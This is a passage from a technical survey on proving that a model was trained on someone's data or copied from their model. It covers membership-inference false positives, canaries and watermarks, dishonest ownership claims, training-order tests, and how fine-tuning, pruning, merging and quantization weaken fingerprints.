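Without random choices of this kind, there is no direct way to measure how often a test would flag an innocent model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this argument about large commercial models in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They imagine a developer who has collected a dataset that includes the disputed record and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the record when the developer has removed it.

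To measure this rate, an accuser would have to train many models the same way on the same data, with the record left out. Researchers can do this with small models of their own. But an outsider does not know what data a commercial developer used or exactly how it trained the model, and repeating the training would be far too expensive anyway.

Zhang and colleagues reject three ways around the problem. The most common is to run the test on data published after the model's training cutoff, which the model cannot have seen, and count the false positives. But, as in the flawed tests of language models described earlier, the test may only be detecting newer topics. The false positive rate on other records is also weak evidence of the rate on the disputed one. Suppose a model trained without the disputed record has a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, but always has a loss of 1 on the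 other records. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would seem to have a false positive rate of zero, while the true rate for the disputed record is 50%.

Another approach is to make the two groups more alike. One team compared research papers from the month before the February 2023 cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with papers from the month after it. This reduces the difference in topics, but it works only for material published close to the cutoff. If the developer had collected its research papers a year before the cutoff, none of the supposed members would be in the training data, and the test would find nothing even if the developer had used the owner's older papers. Some developers also add data after the official cutoff, so the supposed non-members may be in the training data too.

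The most promising of the rejected repairs compares a published text with earlier drafts that its author kept private. Maini and different co-authors suggested this in a 2024 paper on language models. One problem is that the final version is usually more polished than the drafts. A more serious problem, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that publishing a text changes what other people write.

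In one hypothetical example, J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other web pages but removes every excerpt from the books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require rewriting all those pages and training the model again. The same problem affects a real lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, since a model could learn to do that from a book's Wikipedia page.

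### Repairs that work

Zhang and colleagues accept a test if the owner made a random choice that could not have affected an innocent model. A news publisher could, for example, hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page, where only automated crawlers are likely to read it. Such a planted record is called a *canary*. The publisher later asks how likely the suspect model finds the real number compared with the other possible numbers, and claims a match if the real one is among the top *k*. If there are *N* possible numbers,

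false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

For any fixed model, at most *k* of the *N* numbers can rank in the top *k*. If the publisher chose the real number at random and the model's developer never used it, it has at most a *k*/*N* chance of being one of them. Calculating this bound doesn't require retraining the model or knowing anything about its data. To keep the false positive rate to at most 1%, the test must require the real number to rank in the top 1%.

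They also accept watermarked text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and uses slightly more green words than usual when writing. A model trained on the text picks up some of this preference, and the owner can detect it even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Like the marks that MembershipTracker adds to photographs, canaries and watermarks must be added to the data before anyone trains on it.

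The remaining method is to make the model reproduce a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Reproducing several sentences of a news article is therefore strong evidence, while continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing because hardly any other continuation is plausible. This bound is less rigorous than the one for canaries, because the number of plausible continuations can't be counted exactly and the estimate treats them as about equally likely. The developer may also have collected the passage from someone else's page that quoted it.

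Much of this criticism also applies to claims that a model is a copy, because the owner cannot use shadow models to find out what an unknown competitor's methods would produce. Private fingerprint samples do avoid the problem in the Harry Potter example, because people outside the company cannot have quoted or imitated an unpublished scan they have never seen. An owner who also chose at random which scans to train on would meet both conditions for canaries without altering any record.

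### Accusers who craft their evidence

So far the owner has been honest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, a different group from the one that developed MeFA, studied accusers who want to win a case against an innocent developer. They surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting methods, including dataset inference, and described a common procedure. The accuser makes a cryptographic *commitment* to the model and the test samples, which fixes their contents without revealing them, and publishes it with a timestamp. In a dispute, a judge checks that:

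1. the accuser's own model gives the expected responses to the samples
2. the suspect model gives them too
3. the model and samples match the commitment
4. the accuser's timestamp is earlier than the suspect's, if the suspect has one

The timestamp stops an accuser from studying a rival's registered model and then inventing evidence to fit it, but the accuser can still register evidence that will work on models nobody has built yet. Adversarial examples often *transfer*, so an input altered to fool one model fools others as well. An accuser with data similar to the future suspect's can therefore prepare transferable examples and register them before the suspect's model exists. Liu and colleagues report that such false claims succeeded against every method they tested in realistic configurations. Their targets included models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Rekognition, Amazon's commercial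 image-recognition service.

An accuser can also make samples unusually easy to classify. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) do this in *FIT-Print* by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that reduces the loss of the accuser's model. Other models then tend to classify the image correctly with high confidence too. They tested this on three fingerprinting methods that compare the outputs of two models. With ModelDiff, the average distance between independent models and the accuser's model on a set of dog photographs fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The attack was less effective against Zest, where the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' average of 0.095.

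Such images could also cause false positives in tests based on training data, because an independent model would have an unusually low loss on the images. A likelihood ratio would expose the trick, but the judge would have to train the shadow models, since a dishonest accuser could misreport the results.

The risk of a false accusation also depends on the judge's threshold, which Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set. The judge can use the highest score among several independent models, which makes false claims easy, or the lowest score among several known copies, which makes it easy for a thief to escape. The third option is the average over both groups, a compromise they consider the most sensible of the three. They want one threshold for all cases, so the judge has to set it in advance, using their own model and samples. A threshold based on honest samples gives little protection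 against crafted ones. The judge could also run each accuser's samples on a few models known to be independent. Samples designed to implicate as many models as possible should implicate these as well.

Shao and colleagues propose a different defense, FIT-Print. They argue that false claims succeed because the accuser only has to show that two models respond alike, which can be done in many ways. In FIT-Print, the owner must aim for a specific signature, a string of −1s and 1s. The owner alters the test samples until a fixed calculation on the model's outputs produces the signature. The judge then compares the suspect's outputs with the signature rather than with the outputs of the owner's model. Shao and colleagues report that this defeated every false claim they tried and identified every reused model, with no false alarms on independent models. The defense would be weaker if the accuser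 could choose the signature after seeing what most models produce.

FIT-Print needs specially altered inputs, so it does not work with natural training samples. The coin flips in the paired test could serve a similar purpose, because they also produce a random pattern that an independent model would match only by chance. To prevent cheating, the owner would register the 20 pairs before the judge flipped the coins, and would train the final model afterward. Crafting easy or adversarial samples would not help the accuser, because the accuser could not predict which sample in each pair the judge would choose. An accuser could still post the chosen records online and hope that a competitor's crawler collected them. The competitor's model would then show real signs of membership, although its developer had copied nothing from the accuser's model.

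### When two developers have the same data

An independent model can also be wrongly accused without any dishonesty. If two developers download the same public archive and train on it, a membership test will correctly flag the shared records on both models. The mistake is to conclude that one developer copied the other. A better membership score would make this mistake more likely, because it would detect the shared records more reliably.

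Even a small overlap between the fingerprint samples and an independent model's training data can lead to a false accusation. In the earlier example with 20 fingerprint samples and a 10% false positive rate per sample, an independent model had a 0.04% chance of producing eight or more flags. Now suppose that five of the 20 samples also appear in a public archive that the other developer trained on, and that the test flags a true member 95% of the time. The chance of eight or more flags rises to about 15%.

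A model can also be wrongly accused when its training records only resemble the owner's. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) shows that these attacks often misclassify a non-member as a member when it closely resembles one. Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor who uses such an attack to convince a judge that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could discredit the auditor by showing how often the attack is wrong about similar records. They conclude that current attacks can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorized, but not which of those examples it trained on. If a competitor trained on its own photograph of a damaged bamboo slip, an attack could therefore wrongly flag the owner's scan of the same slip.

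Commercial datasets can also overlap without their owners knowing. Szyller and colleagues give the example of a vendor that generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client from the same distribution, such as financial data for one region. Two clients could honestly believe that their data is private and have no easy way to find out that their datasets are nearly the same. Mislabeled samples are otherwise good evidence, but a shared labeling contractor could give both clients the same wrong labels.

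An owner can reduce the risk by using only records that the company created itself and searching public collections for close matches. The paired test also helps if both records in each pair come from the shared source. An independent developer who used the whole archive would have trained on both, so the model should show no consistent preference for the one the owner's coin flip selected. A copy of the owner's model should still show that preference. If the owner has already trained on the whole archive, the random order of the training examples may still help tell the two models apart.

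## Using the order of training examples as evidence

Deciding by coin flip which records enter the training data gives an owner a valid null hypothesis, but few owners do this in advance. Most language model developers already make another random choice when they shuffle their training data, and Kuditipudi and colleagues based their test on this shuffle. A language model tends to give higher probability to text it was trained on late than to text it was trained on early, and a copy of the model keeps this pattern. The owner checks whether the suspect model tends to give higher probability to texts that came later in the training of the owner's model.

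### Why recent examples leave stronger traces

The researchers call the effect *palimpsestic memorization*, after parchments on which traces of erased writing remain visible under newer text. One of them explains the pattern in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), using a single passage inserted into the training of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model's loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps. It then rose slowly to between 2.50 and 2.55, while the loss of a model that had not seen the passage stayed near 2.74.

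Older examples have had longer to fade in this way. Potts plots a model's loss on batches from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of its training. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on the batch from step 75,000 and higher on each earlier batch. It was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model had not yet trained on. A model trained on a different sequence of examples showed no separation between the batches.

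An earlier study of the Pythia models found memorized passages spread evenly across training. Potts thinks it missed the effect by counting only passages that the models could reproduce word for word, which hides small changes in probability. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model on six datasets in turn and found that its internal activations reflected their order, even after 30 more passes over all the data mixed together.

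### A null distribution from the shuffle

To run the test, the owner needs the suspect model's log-likelihood for each text. This is the average log probability per token, which equals the negative of the loss. The table gives invented values for five texts. The reference is a model known to be independent of the owner's training run.

| Text | Position in the owner's run | Suspect's log-likelihood | Reference's log-likelihood | Difference |
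|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notice | 1 | −1.20 | −1.21 | 0.01 |
| Recipe | 2 | −2.90 | −2.93 | 0.03 |
| Poem | 3 | −3.60 | −3.62 | 0.02 |
| News report | 4 | −2.50 | −2.55 | 0.05 |
| Forum post | 5 | −3.10 | −3.16 | 0.06 |

The simpler statistic is the *Spearman correlation* between position and the suspect's log-likelihood. It compares rankings, so the owner ranks the *n* texts by each measure, takes the difference *d* between each text's two ranks, and calculates

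ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

This gives a correlation of −0.5 for the five texts, mainly because the legal notice is easy for any model to predict and happened to come first. The other statistic subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood before ranking, which removes most of the variation in difficulty and gives a correlation of 0.9.

The shuffle could have put the five texts in any of 120 equally likely orders. Five of those orders would give a correlation of at least 0.9, so the p-value is 5/120, or about 0.04. This p-value is valid for any set of texts, even if some are easy for every model or the suspect's developer trained on all of them. If the suspect is independent, its log-likelihoods would have been the same whichever order the owner's shuffle produced. Tests that compare members with non-members usually can't guarantee a valid p-value without assumptions about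 the texts.

Nobody can list every order of 100,000 texts, so the general algorithm samples them:

1. Calculate the statistic for the real order.
2. Shuffle the positions at random *m* times, and recalculate the statistic each time.
3. Count the shuffles that give a statistic at least as high as the real one. If there are *c*, the p-value is (*c* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for an independent suspect, this p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(*m* + 1), 2/(*m* + 1), ..., 1. This is because the real order is effectively one more random shuffle, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the *m* + 1. (The formula in their algorithm omits the 1 added to *c* and could give a p-value of zero, but their theorem has the right range.) The proof works for any statistic. If a developer trained in phases on different kinds of data, the owner can test the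 order within one phase.

In their main experiments, the researchers skip the shuffling and use the t-distribution to convert the correlation to a p-value. For rank correlations, the t-distribution is only a very good approximation, although they call the results exact. The smallest p-values below may therefore be off by orders of magnitude, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

### Results on derived models

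Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 derived from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of open models. The models had 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. Their developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions or match human preferences, and in some cases had averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models.

The paper's abstract reports p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, but its tables show seven exceptions. Four were derived from 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. In three of these, the p-value was between 0.03 and 0.6, and the loss on the original training data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. Fine-tuning had hidden the copying but also badly damaged the models. The other three exceptions were 7-billion-parameter OLMo models with p-values between 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. For two of them, the researchers had the order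 for only the first pass through the data, which leaves a weaker trace than later passes. All 19 models derived from Pythia models with 6.9 or 12 billion parameters had at least one p-value below 10⁻¹⁵.

The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁸ takes about 5,000 texts if the correlation is 0.08, about 300,000 if it is 0.01, and more than 30 million if it is 0.001.

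The paper gives conflicting figures for how much text the main experiments used. The figures in the main text are 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. In the appendix, they are 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens each for Pythia (6.4 million tokens) and 1 million or 5 million sequences for OLMo. The appendix must be right about Pythia, because the base model with 6.9 billion parameters had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴². That p-value requires a correlation of 0.08 with 100,000 sequences but about 0.6 with 100,000 tokens, which is far above the reported range.

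A good reference model can greatly lower the p-value. In a separate experiment with 20 million tokens, the p-value for a Pythia model was 0.21 without a reference and about 10⁻¹⁹ with a reference of the same size trained on nearly the same data in another order. When the reference was Llama 3, which Meta trained on different data, the p-value was 0.008. A company that trained its model once would not have a reference as close as the first, but a smaller model might be enough. A reference with 1.4 billion parameters, about a fifth of the size of the tested model, still gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹.

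The controls support the theorem. The paper's tables contain about 120 comparisons between a model and an order it had not trained on, including one for a Pythia model trained with a different random seed. The lowest p-value was 0.014, and only two were below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about six. The test also revealed an apparent labeling error in pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used model. The p-value was 0.9 for the order of the data named in the model's documentation and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the version with duplicates, so its developers almost certainly trained it on the version with duplicates.

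In one Pythia model, the order of early training examples was still detectable after much further training. After the model had trained for another 70,000 steps on other batches, a test for the order of its first 70,000 steps still gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶.

If the suspect's interface returns only text, the owner can give the model the start of each training text and check whether it produces the correct next token. Trying this once for each of 3 million texts gave a p-value of about 0.0002 for an OLMo model. If the interface also returns probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues expect a test with 64 million tokens to be enough for a p-value below 0.001. They estimate that this test would have cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI's small commercial model.

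### When the learning rate hides the trend

The trend also depends on how the owner trained the model, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted about 7,800 documents at known points. During this stage, the *learning rate*, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, fell steadily to zero. The effect of documents inserted late had less time to fade, but it was also weaker initially.

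Among documents the model had never seen, those inserted in the first 4,000 updates initially gained 0.084 in log-likelihood per token and kept about 21% of that gain. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.022 and kept 82%, so both groups ended the stage with a gain of about 0.018. Over the first 90% of the stage, documents inserted later still ended with slightly larger gains. An order test with enough documents might therefore still work, but the trend could disappear or reverse under another schedule.

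This problem can cause the test to miss copies, but it cannot raise the false positive rate, because the null distribution comes from the shuffle rather than from assumptions about how models memorize. Before testing a suspect model, the owner can measure the trend on the original model and use it to choose a statistic. For example, if early and late texts both leave strong traces, the owner could choose a statistic that detects that pattern, as long as the choice does not depend on the suspect model's responses.

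### When the owner has only the suspect's text

Sometimes an owner cannot query the suspect model and has only text the model may have generated, such as posts from a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues offer two methods for this situation.

One method is to look for phrases that the suspect text shares with the training data. The owner indexes the training data by batch, counts how many sequences of up to eight tokens the text shares with each batch, and correlates the counts with the batch order. This requires no retraining, and checking 12.8 million tokens takes about a minute once the index exists. However, the signal is very faint, so the test needs a lot of text. For text from an unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million (well over 100 novels). The estimate in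 the paper's abstract that several hundred thousand tokens give high power therefore looks optimistic. After 43,000 more training steps, the median was 0.29 even with 19.2 million tokens.

The other method needs much less text but more computation. The owner repeats the end of training several times from a saved checkpoint, reshuffling the data each time. If the suspect text came from the owner's model, it should be more likely under the original model than under the retrained ones. The score is the difference between the original model's log-likelihood and the retrained models' average, divided by the retrained models' standard deviation. For story-writing models with 3 million parameters, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens. The method stopped working when the suspect's developer had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as the original training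 run used.

These p-values assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. In a check on the small models, this assumption made the p-values slightly too high, which makes false accusations less likely. The evidence from large models is much weaker. That experiment used three existing versions of OLMo 2 that had gone through roughly the last 1% of training in different orders, and treated one as the owner's model and the other two as the retrained ones. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.006 for the models with 1 billion parameters and 0.0014 for those with 7 billion. But two retrained models are too few to estimate the spread of scores reliably, and accounting for this with the t-distribution raises the medians to about 0.15 and 0.12. An exact permutation test would need at least 99 retrained models to reach a p-value of 0.01.

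### What a match proves

A low p-value is evidence that the suspect model depends on the owner's training run, but a high one does not show that the suspect's developer never used the owner's data. If a rival stole the dataset, reshuffled it and trained a new model, the p-value would be as random as for an innocent model. The order test cannot catch that rival, though dataset inference aims to. The order test also seems unhelpful against distillation. According to Potts, pilot experiments found a signal only when the new model trained on a massive set of the original's outputs, possibly as large as the original training data.

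A model can match the order of the owner's training run without containing the owner's weights. The Pythia models come in several sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order, and the test detected that order in the models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, although none of these derives from another's weights. Anyone could also train a new model on data in a published order, and a thief could reproduce a secret order by taking a file of already shuffled data and training on it from start to finish. A match with a secret order still means that something private leaked.

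The owner also has to prove that the order is genuine. A dishonest accuser could sort any collection of texts by the suspect model's log-likelihood and present that as the training order, which would give a perfect correlation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) discusses forged training records and proposes that developers commit to their data order in advance. That would not be enough in an ownership dispute, because an accuser could register an order that runs from difficult texts to easy ones, and the simpler statistic would then implicate almost any competent model. As in the paired test, the accuser should register the data before the judge chooses the random seed. The owner need not reveal the whole dataset to the judge. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some texts, such as the Wikipedia articles.

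An owner who kept no record of the training order could compare the models' outputs instead. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of candidate source models and repeatedly test whether any remaining candidate is unusually similar to the suspect model. They add each one that is to a set of likely sources, and stop when none stands out. When a suspect had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the final set included both ancestors 96% of the time, and it contained 2.1 models on average.

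Their guarantee limits the risk of missing a true source but not the risk of naming a wrong one, and it holds only in the limit of very many prompts. Two models can also produce similar outputs without one being derived from the other. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had a similarity score of 0.80 with an independently trained model that used nearly the same data, but only 0.77 with one of its fine-tuned derivatives.

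### Many random samples or a few chosen ones?

VeriDIP can identify a copy from five records because the model's owner picks records that each have a strong effect. The order test typically uses 100,000 texts or more, each of which provides almost no evidence, but it needs no shadow models or held-out data, and the texts don't have to be secret. It suits language models, whose developers train on billions of examples. It would be much less useful for the slip-reading model in the earlier example, which had 10,000 training images. With a correlation of 0.01, even all 10,000 would give a p-value of only about 0.16.

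An owner could in principle strengthen the order test by choosing texts that models memorize easily, provided that the choice does not depend on the training order. The owner could safely rank texts with shadow models trained in other orders, but not with their own model, because its log-likelihoods already reflect the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues sampled texts at random, though they found that the opening tokens of each training example gave a stronger signal than later ones.

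Randomizing which documents to insert makes a test far more efficient than relying on an ordinary shuffle of the training order. Banaei and colleagues chose their insertions with a paired design like the one suggested earlier. Among pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted one gained more in 85% of cases. Their reference model, the official run, was nearly ideal because it used the same seed and the same data apart from the insertions. With this reference, 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time at a significance level of 0.05. A reference trained in a different order required 14 pairs, and the checkpoint from before this stage required 87. By the same approximation, a significance level of one in a million would take about 60 pairs with the nearly ideal reference. The order test needs over a thousand times as many texts, but an owner who kept the training order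 can run it without having held any texts back.

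## What fine-tuning and other weight changes do to the fingerprint

A stolen weight file contains everything the model memorized along with its abilities, so an unmodified copy responds to the fingerprint samples exactly as the original does. But thieves often fine-tune a stolen model for their own product, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or merge it with another model. Any of these changes can weaken the fingerprint, even if the thief isn't trying to hide anything.

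Further training weakens old memories partly because new examples push the weights in other directions. Many developers also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, calculated how much of an old update survives this shrinking. With a learning rate γ and a decay setting λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − γλ, so after many steps

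surviving share ≈ exp(−λ × sum of the learning rates)

If λ is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.0001, about 99% of an old update survives 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, but less than 1% survives 500,000 steps. In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, forgetting was always faster than this, so the formula is best treated as an upper limit on what remains.

Further training can also strengthen the fingerprint. If the new data includes some of the owner's training examples, the model learns them again.

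### Fine-tuning on the owner's own data

Hu and colleagues tested VeriDIP against a fine-tuning schedule known to remove watermarks. The schedule starts with a high learning rate to disrupt the model's decision boundaries, then gradually lowers the rate to restore accuracy. The table shows how many random training samples the owner had to expose to reach a significance level of 0.01 before and after fine-tuning.

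| Dataset | Loss threshold: before → after | Likelihood ratio: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42 → 24 | 23 → 23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 27 → 23 | 17 → 15 |
| Adult | failed → failed | 460 → 430 |
| Health | failed → 3,000 | 250 → 200 |

With selected samples and the likelihood ratio, five samples were still enough for the first three datasets, and the number needed for Health fell from eight to six. By this measure, the fingerprint was at least as strong as before. The evidence for Health is mixed, however, because with 3,000 random samples the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰.

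However, the attacker in this experiment fine-tuned the model on a random 40% of the owner's private training data. For CIFAR-10, that was 7,000 of the 17,500 images, so about nine of the 23 random samples would have been in the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reinforced the model's memory of some training samples. If the other 60% had lost all trace of training, the retrained 40% would have needed 2.5 times the original effect to keep the average unchanged. They don't report the two groups separately, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the old memory survived.

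In tests by Maini and colleagues, the evidence against a fine-tuned copy was weaker than against an unmodified one but still strong. We can conclude little from this experiment about a thief who took the weights but not the data, because that thief would have to fine-tune on other examples.

### Light changes to image generators

Jiang and colleagues modified their CIFAR-10 diffusion model in four ways. Two were fine-tuning runs of 500 iterations. One used the model's normal training objective, and the other trained the model to match general features of its images to those of the training data. The other two modifications added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.01.

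The AUC, originally 0.982, stayed at 0.976 or above in all four cases. At a nominal false positive rate of 10⁻⁴ for samples, membership inference identified 62.9% of members before the changes and between 61.4% and 68.4% afterward. The highest figure came from the larger amount of noise, which is unlikely to have improved the model's memory. Since the thresholds stayed fixed, the noise may have pushed more scores below them for both members and non-members.

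These are small changes compared with a real adaptation. When the same researchers trained a new model on the original's outputs, they used 100,000 iterations, 200 times as many as in the fine-tuning runs. Running 500 iterations at that experiment's batch size of 128 would cover 64,000 images, little more than one pass through CIFAR-10's training set.

Even so, the test can tolerate a lot of forgetting. The hit rate on the 5,000 evidence images could fall from 75% to 10%, and the owner would still meet the safer requirement of 500 hits suggested earlier.

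The experiments on Stable Diffusion used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Jiang and colleagues trained each adapter for 2,000 steps and adapted only the layers that connect the image to the text prompt. The twelve configurations combined three owner models, two adapter sizes and two kinds of training data (new photographs or synthetic images).

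The single result reported for all twelve is an identification rate of 61.4% at the nominal 10⁻⁴ level. This matches the figure for the smaller amount of noise on the CIFAR-10 model, so it may be a copying error. If it is correct, the adapters noticeably weakened the fingerprint, because the rates for the unmodified Stable Diffusion models were between 79.3% and 83.8%.

One of the owner's three models had been fully fine-tuned, so all its weights could differ from the public version's. An adapter limited to a few layers would leave the other layers identical to the owner's. A verifier could then identify the copy just by comparing weights, since this test already requires white-box access.

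### Adding texts for the model to remember

Single texts usually leave weak traces in large language models. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, therefore add stronger ones to a finished model. This makes the method a watermark in the sense used here, but the added texts are ordinary news items, and the check relies on membership inference:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA on 100 chosen texts, for 10 or 20 passes.
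2. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model on 1,000 other texts from the same collection, to serve as a reference.
3. For each of the 100 texts, create five pairs of altered versions by replacing 30% of the tokens. Measure how much higher the suspect model's log-likelihood is for the original text than for the altered versions.
4. Subtract the same measurement for the reference model. A large difference suggests that the suspect model has memorized the text.

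(The paper's formula has the opposite sign, so as written it would flag the least memorized texts.) The *success rate* is the share of the 100 texts that are flagged when the threshold is set to flag at most 5% of unseen texts from the same source. The method needs log-probabilities from the suspect model's interface.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on three sets of instructions and conversations. They made one pass over the 52,000 examples in Alpaca and two passes each over the 6,000 in ShareGPT and the 15,000 in Dolly. Each cell shows the success rate for texts from AG News, then for texts from XSum, another news collection.

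| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After ShareGPT | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 97%, 97% | 90%, 93% | 72%, 93% | 82%, 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98%, 100% | 79%, 96% | 76%, 98% | 78%, 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 100%, 100% | 18%, 15% | 32%, 94% | 89%, 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100%, 100% | 19%, 96% | 19%, 96% | 38%, 91% |

The XSum texts survived well in all but one case, but the AG News texts often did not. Llama 3 lost more of its AG News texts after fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations than on 15,000 instructions, so the amount of new data doesn't explain the losses. Mistral had made only 10 passes over the chosen texts, compared with 20 for the other models, so it may have memorized them less strongly to begin with.

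The low success rates are still useful evidence. With a false positive rate of exactly 5%, an unmarked model would produce about five flags on 100 texts, and the chance of 15 or more would be about 0.0001. Fifteen flags would be convincing in a dispute over one suspect model, but not in a search through thousands of models.

On the fine-tuned Llama 2 models marked with AG News texts, the success rate was between 76% and 79% with the reference model and between 12% and 16% without it. HashChain, a competing method that trains a model to answer ordinary questions with secret code words, failed completely on every fine-tuned model.

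Adding the texts can also make a model worse. Mistral's average score on 16 reasoning and language tasks fell from 59.0% to 54.6% with the AG News texts and to 56.4% with the XSum texts. Llama 2's average fell by 2.4 percentage points with the AG News texts and barely changed with the XSum texts.

### Pruning and merging

*Pruning* removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller. Xu and colleagues marked Llama 2 with AG News texts, then tried four ways of choosing which weights to remove. The table also shows how much pruning damaged an unmarked Llama 2, measured by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better, and the unmarked model's was 48.4 before pruning.

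| How the method chooses weights | Share removed | Perplexity after | Success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest estimated effect on the loss | 20% | 65.9 | 72% | 0.95 |
| At random | 20% | 73.5 | 27% | 0.84 |
| By size (L2 norm) | 5% | 92.5 | 16% | 0.74 |
| By size (L1 norm) | 5% | 99.3 | 13% | 0.74 |

The methods that hid the mark best also damaged the model most. A thief who wanted a usable model would choose the first method, which left most of the mark intact. Under the other three methods, HashChain's success rates were 30% to 40%, higher than EverTracer's.

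*Merging* combines the weights of two models, usually fine-tuned from the same base. Xu and colleagues merged their marked Mistral with Mistral's official instruction-following version. The simplest method, *task arithmetic*, subtracts the base's weights from each model's, multiplies the differences by chosen proportions and adds them to the base. With equal proportions, the success rate was 87%. When the marked model contributed only 10%, the rate fell to 26% and the AUC to 0.73, although Xu and colleagues describe their fingerprinting method as consistently effective even then.

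A different merging method, *TIES*, left the success rate at 96% even when the marked model contributed only 10%. TIES discards each model's smallest changes, then averages only the changes that match the direction chosen for each weight. Where only the marked model's change remains, the merged model presumably keeps it at full strength, regardless of the chosen proportion.

Merging should weaken the shared base model's memorized samples less. Task arithmetic starts from the complete base model and dilutes only what fine-tuning added. The base owner's fingerprint could therefore stay strong in the merged model even after the fingerprint of a company that fine-tuned the base model had faded.

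### Storing the weights less precisely

*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits, and most developers who deploy language models use it. Jiang and colleagues used random noise as a substitute for it, but *Bits and Memories* (Sasi, 2026) measured its effect on memorization directly. Sasi gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages they were known to have memorized and checked whether each model reproduced the other 32 exactly.

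At eight bits per weight, the models reproduced at least 97% as many passages as they did at full precision. With the most accurate four-bit method, the figure was 39% for the model with 160 million parameters, 27% for the 410 million model and 72% for the 1 billion model. The largest model's perplexity rose by only about 4%, so a thief could use four-bit weights to remove some of the memorized text with little loss of quality.

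Sasi concludes that more memorized text survives in larger models, but the three figures do not rise steadily, and the largest model is still small. Exact reproduction is also a stricter test than fingerprinting requires. In the 410-million-parameter model, the average number of correct tokens before the first mistake fell from about 28 to 12. Many passages that failed the test therefore probably left a trace that a likelihood score could detect.

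### How much training would erase a fingerprint?

Several experiments have measured how fast models forget examples that are no longer in their training data. *Exposure* is a logarithmic measure of how easy it is to guess a planted example from a model's responses. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) reports the exposure of examples that were repeated 20 times in a speech model's training and then removed. Within 10,000 steps of their removal, it fell from 14.0 to 5.6, which means the examples had become about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, it was about 2, slightly above the level for examples the model had never been trained on.

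*FOREVER* (2026) found the same fast-then-slow pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, but for whole tasks rather than single examples. If fingerprints fade this way too, surviving a short fine-tuning run is somewhat better evidence of durability than the number of steps suggests.

Bordt and colleagues trained OLMo-7B on benchmark questions, four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. Continuing ordinary training for 25,000 steps (roughly 100 billion tokens, at about 4 million per batch) removed 87% of that gain. A model with about a sixth as many parameters needed about a sixth as many tokens to lose the same share of its gain.

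If a fingerprint's signal weakened by 87%, the owner would need about 59 times as many samples to reach the same p-value, because the number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the signal's strength. A test that used to need 100 samples would need about 5,900. The owner might have that many if the samples are random training texts, but probably not if they are a few carefully chosen ones.

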